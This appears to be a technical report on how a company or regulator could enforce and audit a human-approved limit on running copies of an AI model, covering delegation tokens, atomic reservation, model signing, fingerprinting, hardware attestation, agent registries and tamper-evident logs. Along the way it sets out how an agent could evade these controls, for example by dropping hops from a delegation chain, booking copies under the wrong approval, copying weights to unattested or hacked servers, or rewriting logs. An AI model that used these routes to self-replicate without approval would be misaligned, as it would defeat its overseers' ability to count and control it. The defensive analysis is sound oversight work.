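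**Human Delegation Provenance (HDP).** An HDP token starts with the person's identifier, her request (preferably in her own words) and the limits she declared. The issuer, which is the system or person that creates the token on her behalf, signs this part. Each delegation then adds a signed entry called a hop, with the agent's name, the time and a summary of how the agent understood its task. The signatures are chained:

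- signature 0 covers the person, the request and the limits;
- signature 1 covers signature 0 and hop 1;
- signature 2 covers signature 0, hop 1, signature 1 and hop 2.

If someone changes A's entry in hop 1 after C has joined the chain, every signature from that hop onward fails. An investigator can check all the signatures offline with one public key, even ten years later.

The weakness of the current version is that the issuer makes every signature with the same key. C's hop therefore proves that the issuer recorded C, but not that C took part or knew of it. The approver doesn't have to sign either. If the AI company is the issuer, it could write the whole chain by itself, which is the same problem as with a server that signs approvals for people. Dalugoda plans to let agents sign their own hops as an option in a later version.

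An agent can also remove hops from the end of the chain. Each signature covers only what came before it, so B can delete C's hop and the rest still verifies. A service can check that the last name in the chain matches the agent presenting the token, but this check passes because B is both. B can also fail to record C in the first place. Dalugoda recommends that a component outside the agent's control, such as a gateway that all its requests pass through, write the entries.

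Dalugoda's other answer is that an agent at the end of the recorded chain is accountable for whatever it starts, even "a swarm of a hundred sub-agents". This may be a sensible way to assign blame, but it does little to help enforce a rule about the number of copies, because an investigator who knows that B is responsible still doesn't know whether B started three copies or a hundred.

When a company has several approvals, an agent can record copies under the wrong one. Suppose one manager approved 40 copies for customers and another approved 20 for testing, both on East-2. If the agent records three customer copies beyond the 40 under the testing approval, every signature verifies and the entries stay within both limits. Dalugoda forbids this but concedes that HDP cannot detect it.

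In Nelson's Delegation Receipt Protocol, the user first signs a receipt, which a log must timestamp before the agent may act. A hash of the agent's instructions reveals any later change to them. Nelson designed the protocol to protect users from the companies that build their agents. This protection is weaker inside an AI company, where the user and the builder have the same employer.

When A starts B, it issues a sub-receipt that names the approver's receipt as its parent, and A signs the link. B does the same for C. Before C acts, its software must confirm that C's permitted actions are a strict subset of the parent's, that C's period lies within the parent's, that the chain is not too long, and that A's or B's linking signature is valid. C's receipt therefore leads back to the approver's signature, provided somebody has kept the receipts in between.

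| | Who signs | What the signatures bind | What an investigator can check offline | What needs a live service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth access token | Authorization server | Permission, program and usually the user | Signature and expiry, if the token is of the signed kind | Withdrawal; exchange for a new token |
| HDP token | Issuer, for everyone | Person, request, declared limits and recorded hops | Integrity of everything recorded | Adding a hop |
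| Delegation receipt | User first, then each agent that delegates | Actions, period, instructions and optionally the model | Signatures, permitted actions and period, with saved receipts and timestamps | Withdrawal and reuse |

A machine with the right keys can check offline anything that was fixed when the approver signed the token. To find out whether she has since changed her mind, or how many copies have already started, it needs an up-to-date source. A signed limit of 40 copies therefore can't be enforced without a current count.

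### Fifty requests against a limit of 40

Suppose traffic jumps at 09:00 and the control software sends 50 requests at once. Each carries the same token, which has a valid signature and permits up to 40 copies on East-2. No copies are running yet.

Fifty processes each read the counter, find 0, and start a copy because the limit allows another. If each process then writes down the number it read plus one, the counter ends at 1 while 50 copies run. Each process acts correctly on the number it read, and checking the token more carefully would not help, because its signature and limit are genuine all 50 times.

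Blackburn and colleagues describe the same problem with money. An agent has $5,000 left in its monthly allowance, and two requests for $4,000 arrive together. Their system passes both through a reservation ledger, one after the other. It reserves $4,000 for the first request and refuses the second.

The reservation has to be atomic, meaning that the check and the change to the count happen as one step that no other request can interrupt. For AI copies, the ledger would apply this rule:

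*reserve a place only if running copies + reserved places < 40, and add the reservation in the same step.*

The total of reserved and running places is 0 before the first request reserves one, 1 before the second, and 39 before the fortieth. The fortieth brings the total to 40, so the remaining ten requests have to wait or give up. When a copy starts, its place changes from "reserved" to "running", so the total stays the same. The total cannot pass 40, however the 50 requests are interleaved.

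Reserving places doesn't limit the number of copies if somebody can use a token twice. So the server issues one credential for each reserved place, and the machine that starts the copy marks the credential as used before it loads the weights. This step also has to be atomic, or two machines could accept the same credential at the same moment. Single-use credentials also need reservation, because a server that doesn't reserve places could issue 50 valid credentials when the person approved fewer copies.

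Nelson's draft shows how easy this is to get wrong, because it describes the replay check in two different ways and neither sets the limit at 40 starts. The explanation blocks only simultaneous use of a receipt, which would allow any number of starts one after another, while the pseudocode rejects a second use in the same session, which would allow only one. The pseudocode also looks up the receipt on one line and records its use on the next, so a programmer who copied it literally could recreate the race that the check should prevent.

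A lost connection is harder to handle because the old copy may still be running. Blackburn and colleagues treat the outcome of a payment that times out as unknown, and require the system to find out what happened before trying again. Applied to copies, this means holding the place until somebody confirms that the old copy has stopped. The company may then run 39 copies for a while when customers want 40, but releasing the place early risks running 41.

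This arrangement would also make the 43 starts much easier to explain. The investigator would expect to find 43 used credentials and at least three places released before replacement copies started. If she found 43 used credentials but only two releases, either the ledger was wrong or 41 copies ran at once.

If the approval for 40 copies covers several clusters, they need either a shared ledger or a fixed division of the 40, such as 25 and 15 for two clusters. A fixed division works during a network failure, but one cluster may reject requests while another has unused places. The same choice arises when agents delegate. Agent A, with permission for 40 copies, could give agent B permission for 30 and another agent permission for 30 more. Each permission is narrower than A's, but together they allow 60 copies. Keeping the total within 40 requires either subtracting each grant from A's remaining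 allowance or keeping a shared count of copies.

The *Provable Authority* paper concerns payments, reports no tests, and was written by executives of the company that sells the system. But the case for atomic reservation doesn't depend on it, because databases have used the technique for decades to prevent the same seat from being sold twice. Zhou and Zhang also point out that the guarantee offered by Bounded Agents, a research system that enforces budgets, holds only if decisions to admit actions are made one at a time.

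### Narrowing, expiry and withdrawal

A permission should shrink, or at least not grow, each time an agent passes it on. Some tokens, such as Macaroons, enforce this mathematically. To add a restriction, the holder computes a new signature from the old signature and the restriction, then passes on only the new one. The recipient can add further restrictions but can't work backwards to remove any. This prevents an agent from passing on more permission than it has, but doesn't ensure that it chooses sensible restrictions. In some of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, a language model helps choose them. HDP hops don't narrow permissions because they record actions instead.

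An expired token does not stop a copy that is already running. The approval record also sets the time by which the copies must stop, so the company needs either a timer on each machine or a requirement that every copy renew its permission at short intervals. The 24-hour default in Dalugoda's March design would have been too short for a three-day approval. The October version has no default, and expiry no longer affects whether a token passes verification. Instead, an auditor reports any hop recorded after the period ended.

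Clocks also disagree slightly. Nelson recommends a tolerance of up to five minutes, so a cluster that allowed the full five minutes could have accepted the early start at 08:58 on 6 May. A regulator might reasonably accept that, but it would help if the approval record stated the tolerance.

Withdrawing approval is harder, because if the approver changes her mind on 7 May, tokens already issued still have valid signatures. A machine can check each token with the server before starting a copy, but then starting copies depends on that server. Alternatively, it can check a recent signed list of withdrawn permissions. Blackburn and colleagues set a maximum age for such a list, which is lower for riskier payments. With a limit of ten minutes, a new copy could start almost ten minutes after the withdrawal.

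The withdrawal must also reach B and C. Zhou and Zhang note that a delegated agent can carry on after its parent has changed plans. They describe a scheme, VERA, that treats delegations as a network and lets an agent keep its access as long as one independent path of authority remains. This is probably right for a copy that two managers separately approved, but a manager who withdrew her approval might be surprised to find the copy still running.

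### Replay and stolen tokens

Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. Someone who copies one from a log file can present it again in a replay attack. Short lifetimes and single use limit the damage. A stronger defence ties the token to a private key that the holder must use to sign each request, so a stolen token is useless without the key. In Blackburn and colleagues' design, an agent uses a temporary key for one session, and a longer-lived key in protected hardware authorizes that temporary key.

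As they admit, this fails if malicious code is already running inside the legitimate program. For a rule against self-copying, the danger may lie in the legitimate program itself. A model can start another copy without stealing a token if the company has already placed a token and its key in the model's working environment.

So the model should not hold the credential. Blackburn and colleagues let an agent propose a payment, but only separate software with fixed rules can execute it. Zhou and Zhang describe similar systems, in which an intermediary holds the credentials and carries out only the operation the user approved. An AI company could let the model ask for more copies while the control software obtains and uses the credentials. This separation prevents more unapproved copying than any improvement in the token format, but only on machines the control software manages.

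### Which of these schemes are in use

OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect are widely used on the web. The Model Context Protocol, a widely adopted way to connect AI models to tools, supports the newer OAuth 2.1. South and colleagues' proposed delegation credential builds on this infrastructure.

HDP and the Delegation Receipt Protocol are both Internet-Drafts, with the same unofficial status as Schrock's. HDP has working software, but at the time of the October draft it still implemented the previous version, including the checks that Dalugoda had just removed. In March, Dalugoda put the time to verify a ten-hop chain at under two milliseconds. This suggests that speed will not be the obstacle, but it doesn't show how the records would hold up in a dispute. Nelson offers an open-source toolkit and a hosted service for trying the protocol, but neither is an independent test of it.

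Another draft, AIMS, is meant to combine existing standards into a complete system for identifying and authorizing agents. Otsuka and colleagues rate it as only a partial solution because it was an individual submission with unfinished security sections when they reviewed it in April 2026.

A company could start enforcing the limit of 40 this year without waiting for these drafts. It could run an ordinary authorization server with an atomic counter, issue a single-use token for each place, and put the hash of the signed approval record in every token. It would also have to archive a record of each token after use, which authorization servers don't necessarily do by default.

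## How can a running copy be matched to its approval?

Suppose the company in the example had run its token system well. Its archive contains a used credential for each of the 43 starts, and each credential includes the hash of the approval record that the head of deployment signed. The investigator can be fairly confident that the control software had permission each time it ordered a start, but she still doesn't know what the machines loaded. If an engineer had replaced the weights file in storage on the evening of 6 May, every later start would have had a valid credential and run the wrong model.

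Matching a running copy to its approval requires records that connect the approver's signature to the contents of a particular machine's memory. Different people and programs make these records, mostly for purposes unrelated to approval, so the connection can break in several places.

| From | To | What connects them | How the connection breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval record | Weights | The hash that the approver signed | She approved a name, or the hash of a file that no machine loads |
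| Weights | Signed model package | A signed list of file hashes | The package holds an older version with an equally valid signature |
| Signed model package | Start order | The package's hash in the order | The order asks for "latest", and somebody changes what that means |
| Start order | Machine | A single-use credential and the copy's own identifier | Several copies share one identifier |
| Machine | Running copy | The machine's measurement of what it loaded | The file changes after the measurement |

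### What a signed model package contains

A model usually arrives as a folder of files. The weights may be in dozens of parts, and the folder also holds configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a format for signing such folders, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). The signing software hashes every file, lists the hashes, and signs the list once. Anyone who receives the folder can hash the files again and compare the results with the signed list.

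Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the signature as a separate file with three layers. The innermost layer is the list of hashes, written in a standard format called an in-toto statement. The middle layer is an envelope that holds the statement and its signature. The outer layer adds the certificate or public key needed to check the signature (*Sentry*, 2025).

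The signer can use her own private key or sign through Sigstore, a service that frees developers from managing long-lived keys. With Sigstore, an engineer logs in through an identity provider such as Google. Sigstore's certificate authority accepts that login as sufficient proof of her identity, according to Sigstore's *Security model*, and issues a short-lived certificate. The software then signs the model, and a public log records the signing. To check the signature, the investigator enters the identity and login provider she expects, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows.

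Anyone who takes over the engineer's account can therefore sign in her name. Sigstore's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises signers to watch the log for signatures they did not make, which helps only if someone does. A company with unreleased models would probably prefer its own keys anyway, because competitors could see in a public log when it signed something.

The team that releases the model normally signs it once, perhaps months before anyone asks for 40 copies, and the head of deployment may never see the signature. A valid model signature shows that the files are the ones the release team signed, but not that anyone has permission to run them. Google (2025) also states that the signature protects users only if nobody had compromised the systems that trained the model. If someone had, the release team would have signed the damaged model without knowing it.

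Build provenance is a record of where the files came from. With in-toto, each step in making software can produce a signed statement of its inputs and outputs. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far a reader can rely on such statements, partly by whether an engineer could have written them herself or a separate build service signed them. Otsuka and colleagues describe how the SLSA and Sigstore projects are extending these records to AI models, including their training and fine-tuning.

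A provenance statement would have helped on 8 May, when an engineer deployed a fine-tuned version of the customer support model. It would have listed the approved hash as the input and the new hash as the output, along with the time and job name. The investigator could then have identified the unfamiliar file within minutes and stopped treating it as a possible theft, though the approval still would not have covered it.

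Provenance can also cover the software around the model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that a model depends on libraries and hardware drivers, which a check of the weights alone misses.

### What the machines check at start-up

A company that signs every model can still run unsigned ones unless its machines refuse to load files that fail the signature check. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examined this step in KServe, widely used software for running models on Kubernetes, a common program for managing clusters of computers. Usually, a small helper program downloads the weights when a copy starts and passes them to the program that will run the model. Security tools inspect the request to start the copy before the weights arrive, and nothing on this path verifies the download afterward.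 If somebody has swapped the file in storage, the copy still starts and serves customers.

One remedy is to package the model as a container image, the sealed bundle companies normally use to ship server software. The start order can then identify the image by its hash, and Kubernetes will fetch exactly that image. The other remedy is for the helper to hash what it downloads and stop if the hash is wrong. Kliukovkin has proposed this second remedy to the KServe developers, who were still reviewing it in July 2026.

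Computing the hash while a model downloads adds almost no time, so speed is a poor reason to skip the check. Kliukovkin timed a download of 140 GB, about the size of a model with 70 billion parameters. Computing the hash during the download added less than 0.1 percent to the time. Computing it afterwards, in a second pass over the disk, lengthened the job from 37 minutes to 57. These figures come from one rented machine, but the comparison should hold for others with similar disks and networks.

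An investigator should ask how the company configured the signature check. In the proposal, a strict mode stops the copy from starting if verification fails for any reason, including a missing signature, because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature file. A second mode only prints a warning and starts the copy anyway, so a company using it could still truthfully report that it "verifies model signatures".

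Even the strict mode has gaps, because the helper checks the files only once. If the program running the model crashes and restarts by itself, Kubernetes doesn't run the helper again, and the new process loads whatever is on the disk. In the example, three of the 43 starts may have been such restarts. Another program that shares the disk could also have altered the files after the check. Kliukovkin assumes that such programs are trustworthy, which is reasonable when the feared attacker is outside the company, but much less so when it might be an AI agent with an account on the cluster.

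A signature check alone also accepts any version the release team has signed. Suppose the approver authorized version 3.2, but somebody put 3.1 back into storage, perhaps because 3.1 lacks a later safety fix. The signature on 3.1 is genuine, so the copy would start. Requiring the exact hash from the approval record prevents this, which is another reason for the approver to sign the hash and for the start order to repeat it.

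### Why compression breaks the match

Comparing hashes works only if the machines load the exact file that was approved. Companies often run a compressed version instead, with the model's weights rounded, and the only way to get that version's hash from the approved file is to repeat the compression.

Repeating it turns out to be difficult. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked at the 200 most-downloaded repositories of compressed models in one popular format, GGUF, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Two had no usable weights file. For none of the other 198 had the publisher recorded everything that Liu and Tsai's procedure requires for an outsider to make the same file again. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of them. What every publisher had left out was a record of the computing environment, such as the compiler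 settings. (The format has no field for it, so the zero says as much about the format as about the publishers.)

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four of these repositories. They could reproduce one from the published descriptions alone. After they supplied two missing details, seven of the eight were bit-for-bit identical on one common type of processor, and five were on another. The missing details were a compiler setting for arithmetic and which parts of the model the publisher had compressed less than the rest.

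The compiler setting matters because a processor can compute *a* × *b* + *c* in one step, rounding once, or in two steps, rounding twice, and the two answers may differ in the last digit. The compression program works through the weights in small blocks and searches for the best scale for each one. When two scales are almost equally good, a difference in the last digit can change which one the program picks, and therefore which numbers it stores. Liu and Tsai got the same file every time on a single machine, but three of the four compression formats they tested gave different files on two types of machine with default settings. Turning off the one-step calculation made the files match in all four formats, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model they checked.

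Two honest engineers can compress the same approved weights and get different hashes. An investigator therefore can't treat a mismatch as evidence of tampering, and a dishonest engineer can exploit that. Liu and Tsai estimate that someone could alter about 0.2 percent of the weights at random without exceeding the differences that honest compression produces. Their statistical test did not detect a targeted change.

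The maker's signature on a compressed file identifies who made it, but doesn't show whether it was made from the approved weights. The approver should therefore sign the hash of the compressed file that the machines will load, and the company should keep everything an investigator would need to recreate that file from the original weights, including the calibration file, a set of measurements that guides the rounding. When Liu and Tsai recomputed a calibration file from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly, and using it changed 141 of the 335 blocks of numbers in the finished model.

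### Recognizing a model after it has changed

If nobody kept the recipe, or the investigator has found a weights file of unknown origin, she can try model fingerprinting. This method looks for features that survive compression and further training, and scores how likely it is that one model descends from another. Unlike a hash comparison, it can produce both false negatives and false positives. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) defines the true positive rate as the share of real descendants that a method recognizes, and the false positive rate as the share of unrelated models that it wrongly reports as descendants.

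Some fingerprints are already in the model. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the pattern of a model's internal activity when it refuses a request. In the paper's test, the method assigned all 76 modified models to the correct family out of six. Compressed models gave the clearest results, and models merged from two others gave the least clear. Among eight models trained independently by different developers, the average similarity was below 0.01, on a scale where identical models score 1.

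A perfect score on 76 models is encouraging, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 4 percent. The correct family was also always among the six choices, which an investigator with a file from a rented server cannot assume. Errors matter more in a wide search, since a false positive rate of 1 percent would produce about 20 false matches among 2,000 unrelated files.

Methods also differ in which changes to a model they can handle. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared several of them on fine-tuned, compressed, trimmed and merged models. Two that work directly on the weights gave much lower similarity scores on some heavily fine-tuned models, while the paper's own method stayed close to 1 on all of them. Each of these papers tests its authors' own method, so the results are probably somewhat flattering.

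A developer can also insert a fingerprint, usually by changing the model so that a secret phrase produces a particular answer. In *FPEdit* (2025), ordinary questions never triggered the answer in any of four models, but the fingerprint weakened as testers merged in more of a model without it. The fingerprints in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) survived compression and, in most models, fine-tuning on two public datasets. A company could in principle give each cluster a version with a different phrase to learn which cluster a stolen file came from. The approver would then have to approve one hash per cluster.

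Fingerprints can mislead if an accuser chooses the test inputs. *SELF* (2025) describes an attack on an earlier method, HuRef, in which specially chosen inputs raised the measured similarity of two unrelated models from 28 to 95 percent without changing either model. An accuser could use this attack to claim that somebody else's model was a stolen copy of hers, so the parties should agree on the inputs before anyone examines the suspect file.

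The larger difficulty is that a fingerprint identifies a family of related versions. The approved version, the fine-tuned version of 8 May and every earlier release would probably all match. The investigator could use a match to establish that the unfamiliar file came from the customer support model, but she would still need the approval record to decide whether anyone had allowed it to run.

### Giving each copy its own name

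All copies that correctly loaded the approved model have the same hash, so the hash can't distinguish a copy that crashed from the one that replaced it. Each copy also needs its own identifier. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Chan and colleagues, proposes combining a system identifier, shared by every instance of a system, with an instance identifier unique to each.

Chan and colleagues define an instance more narrowly than this report defines a copy. They would give each new chat its own identifier, for example, but one running copy may handle hundreds of chats at once. A company that used their scheme to count copies would have to attach the second part to the running copy instead of the chat. Chan and colleagues also concede that a deployer may not be able to detect every new instance.

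A company also needs a rule for identifying instances that are restarted or combined. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that a reloaded instance should keep its old identifier, so that its history stays attached to it, and that a new instance made by combining several others should get a new identifier with links to the old ones. A company could reasonably choose different rules, provided it wrote them down and its software followed them.

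Software often doesn't follow the declared policy on which copies count as the same. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) shows how a record system can consistently apply a different rule, one that nobody has declared, even though every entry is correct. Suppose a company's policy is that a restarted copy keeps its identity, but its control software issues a new identifier at every start. After three restarts among 40 copies, the log lists 43 identifiers, and no entry contradicts another. Case's test is to look for one pair of records that the policy treats as the same copy and the software treats as different copies, such as the records of a crashed copy and its replacement.

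The opposite error is worse for a limit on the number of copies. If the software reuses an identifier when a machine loses its connection, the old copy and the new one may run at the same time under one name, and the log will show 40 copies when there are 41. Case's test does not count this as a failure, because it covers only things that the software has wrongly split. An investigator would have to check separately for identifiers active on two machines at once.

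Many companies already identify running programs with SPIFFE, an open standard, and SPIRE, the software that issues SPIFFE identities. Otsuka and colleagues describe how a SPIRE program on each machine examines the process that asks for an identity, including the account it runs under, the hash of its container image and the cloud machine it is on. If these match the registered values, the process receives a short-lived certificate. A stray program on the same machine therefore can't obtain the customer support model's certificate just by asking. Block, a payments company, uses this system in production.

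SPIRE usually doesn't check the model's weights. In the KServe arrangement, the helper downloads the weights separately, so the hash of the container image doesn't cover them, and a copy with the wrong model could receive a valid certificate. Engineers also often register one identity for a whole service, so all 40 copies may have the same name unless the company registers each one separately.

An identifier proves little if it can be copied with the model. If it is written in a configuration file, anyone who copies the folder copies the identifier too, so an unapproved copy will have the same identifier as the approved one. A private key stored in the same folder has the same problem. As Otsuka and colleagues point out, files of this kind can be duplicated without limit, and nothing cryptographic distinguishes the duplicates. The identifier has to depend on something that isn't copied with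 the files, which in practice means a key inside the machine's hardware.

### How hardware attestation works

Attestation lets a machine with such a key report what it has loaded, even to someone who doesn't trust its owner. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor whose memory the machine's ordinary operating system cannot read or alter. To check one of the 40 copies, a verifier would follow these steps.

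1. **Measurement.** When the protected area starts, the processor hashes the software that it loads. That software then loads the model, hashes the weights, and adds the result to the evidence.
2. **Challenge.** The verifier sends the machine a random number that she has never used before.
3. **Quote.** The hardware signs the measurements together with her number. A chain of certificates connects the signing key to the chip's manufacturer.
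4. **Comparison.** The verifier checks the signature and the number, then compares each measurement with a list of approved values.

The random number stops a machine from sending an old quote that it recorded while running the right model. The list of approved values links the quote to the human decision. For example, Microsoft's Azure cloud service publishes a policy that names the approved model, supporting software and standing instructions for one of its AI services, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). The investigator has to check that the hash on such a list is the one the approver signed, because an administrator may be able to add another.

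The processor measures only the software that starts in the protected area. That software computes a hash of the model's weights and adds it to the evidence. *Attestable Audit* (2026) says that the verifier trusts this hash because she has verified the program that computed it. She can verify the program if it is open source, even when the weights are secret. If the company keeps the program secret too, she has to trust a hash from software she can't inspect.

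*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes software that hashes the weights once at start-up and reuses the hash in every later quote. This saves time, but a later quote is then reliable only if the software has kept the model unchanged since start-up.

Attestation was impractical for large models until recently because it did not extend to groups of AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still listed this as the central limitation in April. In August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a system in which a verifier can check the main processor and the AI chips together, with encrypted connections between the chips. The slowdown also seems tolerable. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports under 7 percent for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion.

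A company can go further and require a copy to pass attestation before it starts. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a service that gives a program its secrets only after it has passed attestation. If the company encrypted its weights, that secret could be the decryption key. A key server would release the key only to a machine whose quote matched the approval record, and only while one of the 40 places was free. For every start, the server would record the approval, the weights, the hardware and the time. This is probably the most reliable way to connect a copy to its approval with existing technology, though the company would have to assemble the system from separate parts.

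### What attestation leaves out

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that trusted execution environments mainly resist attacks by software, such as a compromised operating system. They protect a customer well against a cloud provider's malware. Under a rule about AI copies, however, the party under suspicion may be the company that owns the machines, and its staff can open the cases and attach equipment. A regulator relying on quotes would therefore also want some control over the building.

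A quote also describes only one copy and doesn't show how many others exist. An operator could produce valid quotes for forty copies while running a forty-first. The key server described above can count the copies it allows to start, but not those started from an unencrypted duplicate of the weights.

A machine can run a model without attesting to it. If somebody had copied the weights to a rented server, the server would have run them without producing a quote, and the quotes from East-2 would all have remained valid. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies the same gap at the level of states, where a government could present certificates for its declared computing centers and use an undeclared one for secret work. One proposed answer is a tamper-proof chip that runs only what has been authorized. Such chips would face major technical obstacles and serious objections,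 and they would not restrict the hardware that people already own.

### Registering each copy under its creator

Another approach is a registry that makes it hard for copies with no record to operate. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes one as part of a larger legal system for AI agents. Every agent would have an entry that leads to a responsible person or company. When an agent created another, whether a copy of itself or a helper with a different job, the new agent would be registered as its creator's child before it did anything.

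A child agent could never have more authority than its parent. A policy written in advance would state whether an agent may replicate, for what purpose, how many times, through how many generations, and on which models and machines. Software outside the agent's control would check each replication against this policy before allowing it. If the responsible person withdrew the parent's authority, every descendant would lose its credentials too. Blycha and colleagues also forbid an agent to approve requests from agents it created, since the group would then be supervising itself.

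A family tree of this kind would show which agent started which, which cannot be learned from hashes and quotes. If agent A started agent B and B started C, an investigator could read that lineage from the registry, along with the limits that applied at each step. Delegation tokens can carry similar information, but only if the agents preserve it.

Whether the arrangement counts as "explicit human approval" is debatable. The human decides once, when writing the policy, because agents replicate too fast for anyone to consider each case. The ministers' phrase "approval or permission" would probably cover this, but the scientists' demand for human approval and assistance might not, at least where a policy allowed an agent to create hundreds of others without further human contact.

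The registry would also count agents, not copies, and the two numbers can differ widely because one copy can serve many agents. Connecting the registry with East-2 would require each entry to include the hash of the weights and the identifier of the copy the agent was using, preferably with a quote from the hardware.

Blycha and colleagues accept that an agent trying to escape control won't register its copies, and that none of their mechanisms prevents someone or something from copying an openly available model onto hardware outside the system. They rely instead on banks, airlines and other businesses refusing to deal with unregistered agents, which would make it hard for an unregistered copy to buy anything. They also admit that agents created before registration begins would have no record of who made them, which weakens the registry a little more with each year of delay.

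Refusing service to unregistered copies would somewhat hinder a copy that wanted to rent a server, because it would need to pay, and the hosting company could ask for its registration. Refusal would be less effective if the copy could use a stolen card and pose as a human customer. It would not stop a copy on a hacked computer, which would need neither a payment nor a contract.

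## How can later changes to a log be detected?

A copy on a hacked computer leaves nothing in the company's records. For the copies on East-2, the investigator's main source is the deployment log, which the company under investigation wrote and has stored. Before she relies on the 43 starts it lists, she needs some assurance that nobody edited the log between May and the day she received it.

### What each entry should contain

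Every entry needs a sequence number, a time, the type of event, the copy's own identifier, the machine, and the program or account that gave the order. The other fields depend on the event.

| Event | Additional fields | What an investigator can decide with them |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Hash of every file loaded; hash of the approval record; identifier of the used credential | Whether the approval covered this copy |
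| Move | Old and new machine; time at which the old machine stopped running it | Whether two copies ran during the move |
| Restart | The start fields; identifier of the copy it replaces; reason | Whether it was a permitted replacement |
| Stop | Reason; whether the machine confirmed the stop or the software assumed it after losing contact | How many copies ran at once, and whether any outlasted the approval |

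The hash of the approval record links each start to the approver, and only the original record matches that hash. A reference such as "approval 812" would be easier to read, but anyone who runs the approvals database could put a different record under that number.

The log should also include refusals. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes logging a person's decision to deny or modify an agent's request as well as each approval. Suppose the cluster refuses to start three customer copies because 40 are already running, and a minute later an agent starts three copies under the approval for testing. If the log leaves out the refusals, those look like ordinary test copies.

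A missing field can do more damage than a missing entry. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that compliance with a rule cannot be determined from a log if the rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, however many events the log records. For example, checking the limit of 40 copies at once requires knowing when each copy stopped. A log that listed all 43 starts but no stops would not show whether 40 or 43 copies had run together.

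### A hash chain with three entries

In a hash chain, the hash stored with each entry covers both the entry's text and the previous hash:

*h*<sub>1</sub> = H(entry 1)

*h*<sub>2</sub> = H(*h*<sub>1</sub>, entry 2)

*h*<sub>3</sub> = H(*h*<sub>2</sub>, entry 3)

Suppose the log for the afternoon of 8 May has three entries, and the middle one records that copy 41 started with the fine-tuned weights. An engineer later changes the weights hash in that entry from e03f to 7c1e, the hash of the approved weights, so that copy 41 looks authorized. The hashes here are invented and shortened to four characters.

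| Entry | Chain hash before the edit | Chain hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 14:02, stop, copy 17 | a41d | a41d |
| 2. 14:05, start, copy 41, weights e03f (changed to 7c1e) | 5b90 | c772 |
| 3. 14:09, start, copy 42, weights 7c1e | d3e8 | 06fa |

If the engineer changes only the text, the investigator's software recomputes the second hash and gets c772, which doesn't match the 5b90 in the log. If he also replaces 5b90 with c772, the check fails at the third entry, because the logging software had computed that entry's hash, d3e8, from 5b90.

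But someone who controls the whole log can also recompute all the later hashes, which would take an ordinary computer only a few seconds in a log of a million entries. Once the engineer has replaced d3e8 with 06fa, every check succeeds. The investigator could then detect the change only if somebody outside the company had kept a record of d3e8.

Signing the entries doesn't make later changes detectable if the company holds the signing key, because it can sign the altered entries too. Nian and colleagues grade log protection as 0 (none), 1 (append-only), 2 (hash-chained) or 3 (signed), but a company with its own signing key could reach level 3 and still rewrite its log.

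Some chains use a shared secret in place of a key pair. Schrock points out that the keeper of such a chain can rewrite it undetectably, and that only someone with the same secret can check it. Signing an old log also doesn't show that it was unaltered before the signing. If a company first signs its May log on 20 May, the signature is no evidence that the entries were still intact just before then.

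### Erasing the keys to old entries

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes an older method that requires little computation and prevents an intruder who takes over the logging machine from reading earlier entries or changing them unnoticed. An earlier version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the steps. The logging machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry, it uses the current key to compute a check value, hashes that key to get the next one, and erases the old key.

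Nobody can reverse a hash, so an intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 but can't work out any earlier key. If he alters entry 499, the trusted machine will detect the change, because it still has the first key and can derive all the others. It can't detect false entries he writes from 501 onward.

An attacker can also delete the log. Schneier and Kelsey say that cryptography can reveal a deletion but can't prevent one. Preventing deletion requires something physical, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout.

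The method is much weaker if the company itself is under suspicion from the beginning. A dishonest company could save the first key before the machine erased it, and then write any history it wanted. The trusted machine would detect this only if it had collected the original entries before the company changed them. Schneier and Kelsey therefore let the frequency of collection depend on how often the logging machine is expected to be compromised.

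They also suggest that machines record the latest hash of each other's chains. An intruder who rewrote East-2's log would then also have to rewrite the log of every cluster that had stored one of its hashes. This would help less against a company that runs all the clusters than against an intruder in one of them, so hashes exchanged between rival companies would be better evidence.

### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

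In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach assumed that the party keeping the log was never trustworthy. They wanted outsiders to be able to check the log often, which is slow with a plain hash chain because a reader has to recompute every hash between the entry being checked and the end of the log.

Software can use a Merkle tree to detect later changes to a log. It hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until only one hash, the root, is left. Changing any entry changes the root.

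To prove that a log contains a particular entry, the company supplies the entry and the few other hashes needed to recompute the root. This is an inclusion proof. Suppose the log has eight entries and the investigator wants to check the eighth. Her software takes these steps:

1. It hashes entry 8.
2. It combines the result with the hash of entry 7.
3. It combines that result with the joint hash of entries 5 and 6.
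4. It combines that result with the joint hash of entries 1 to 4, and compares the outcome with the root.

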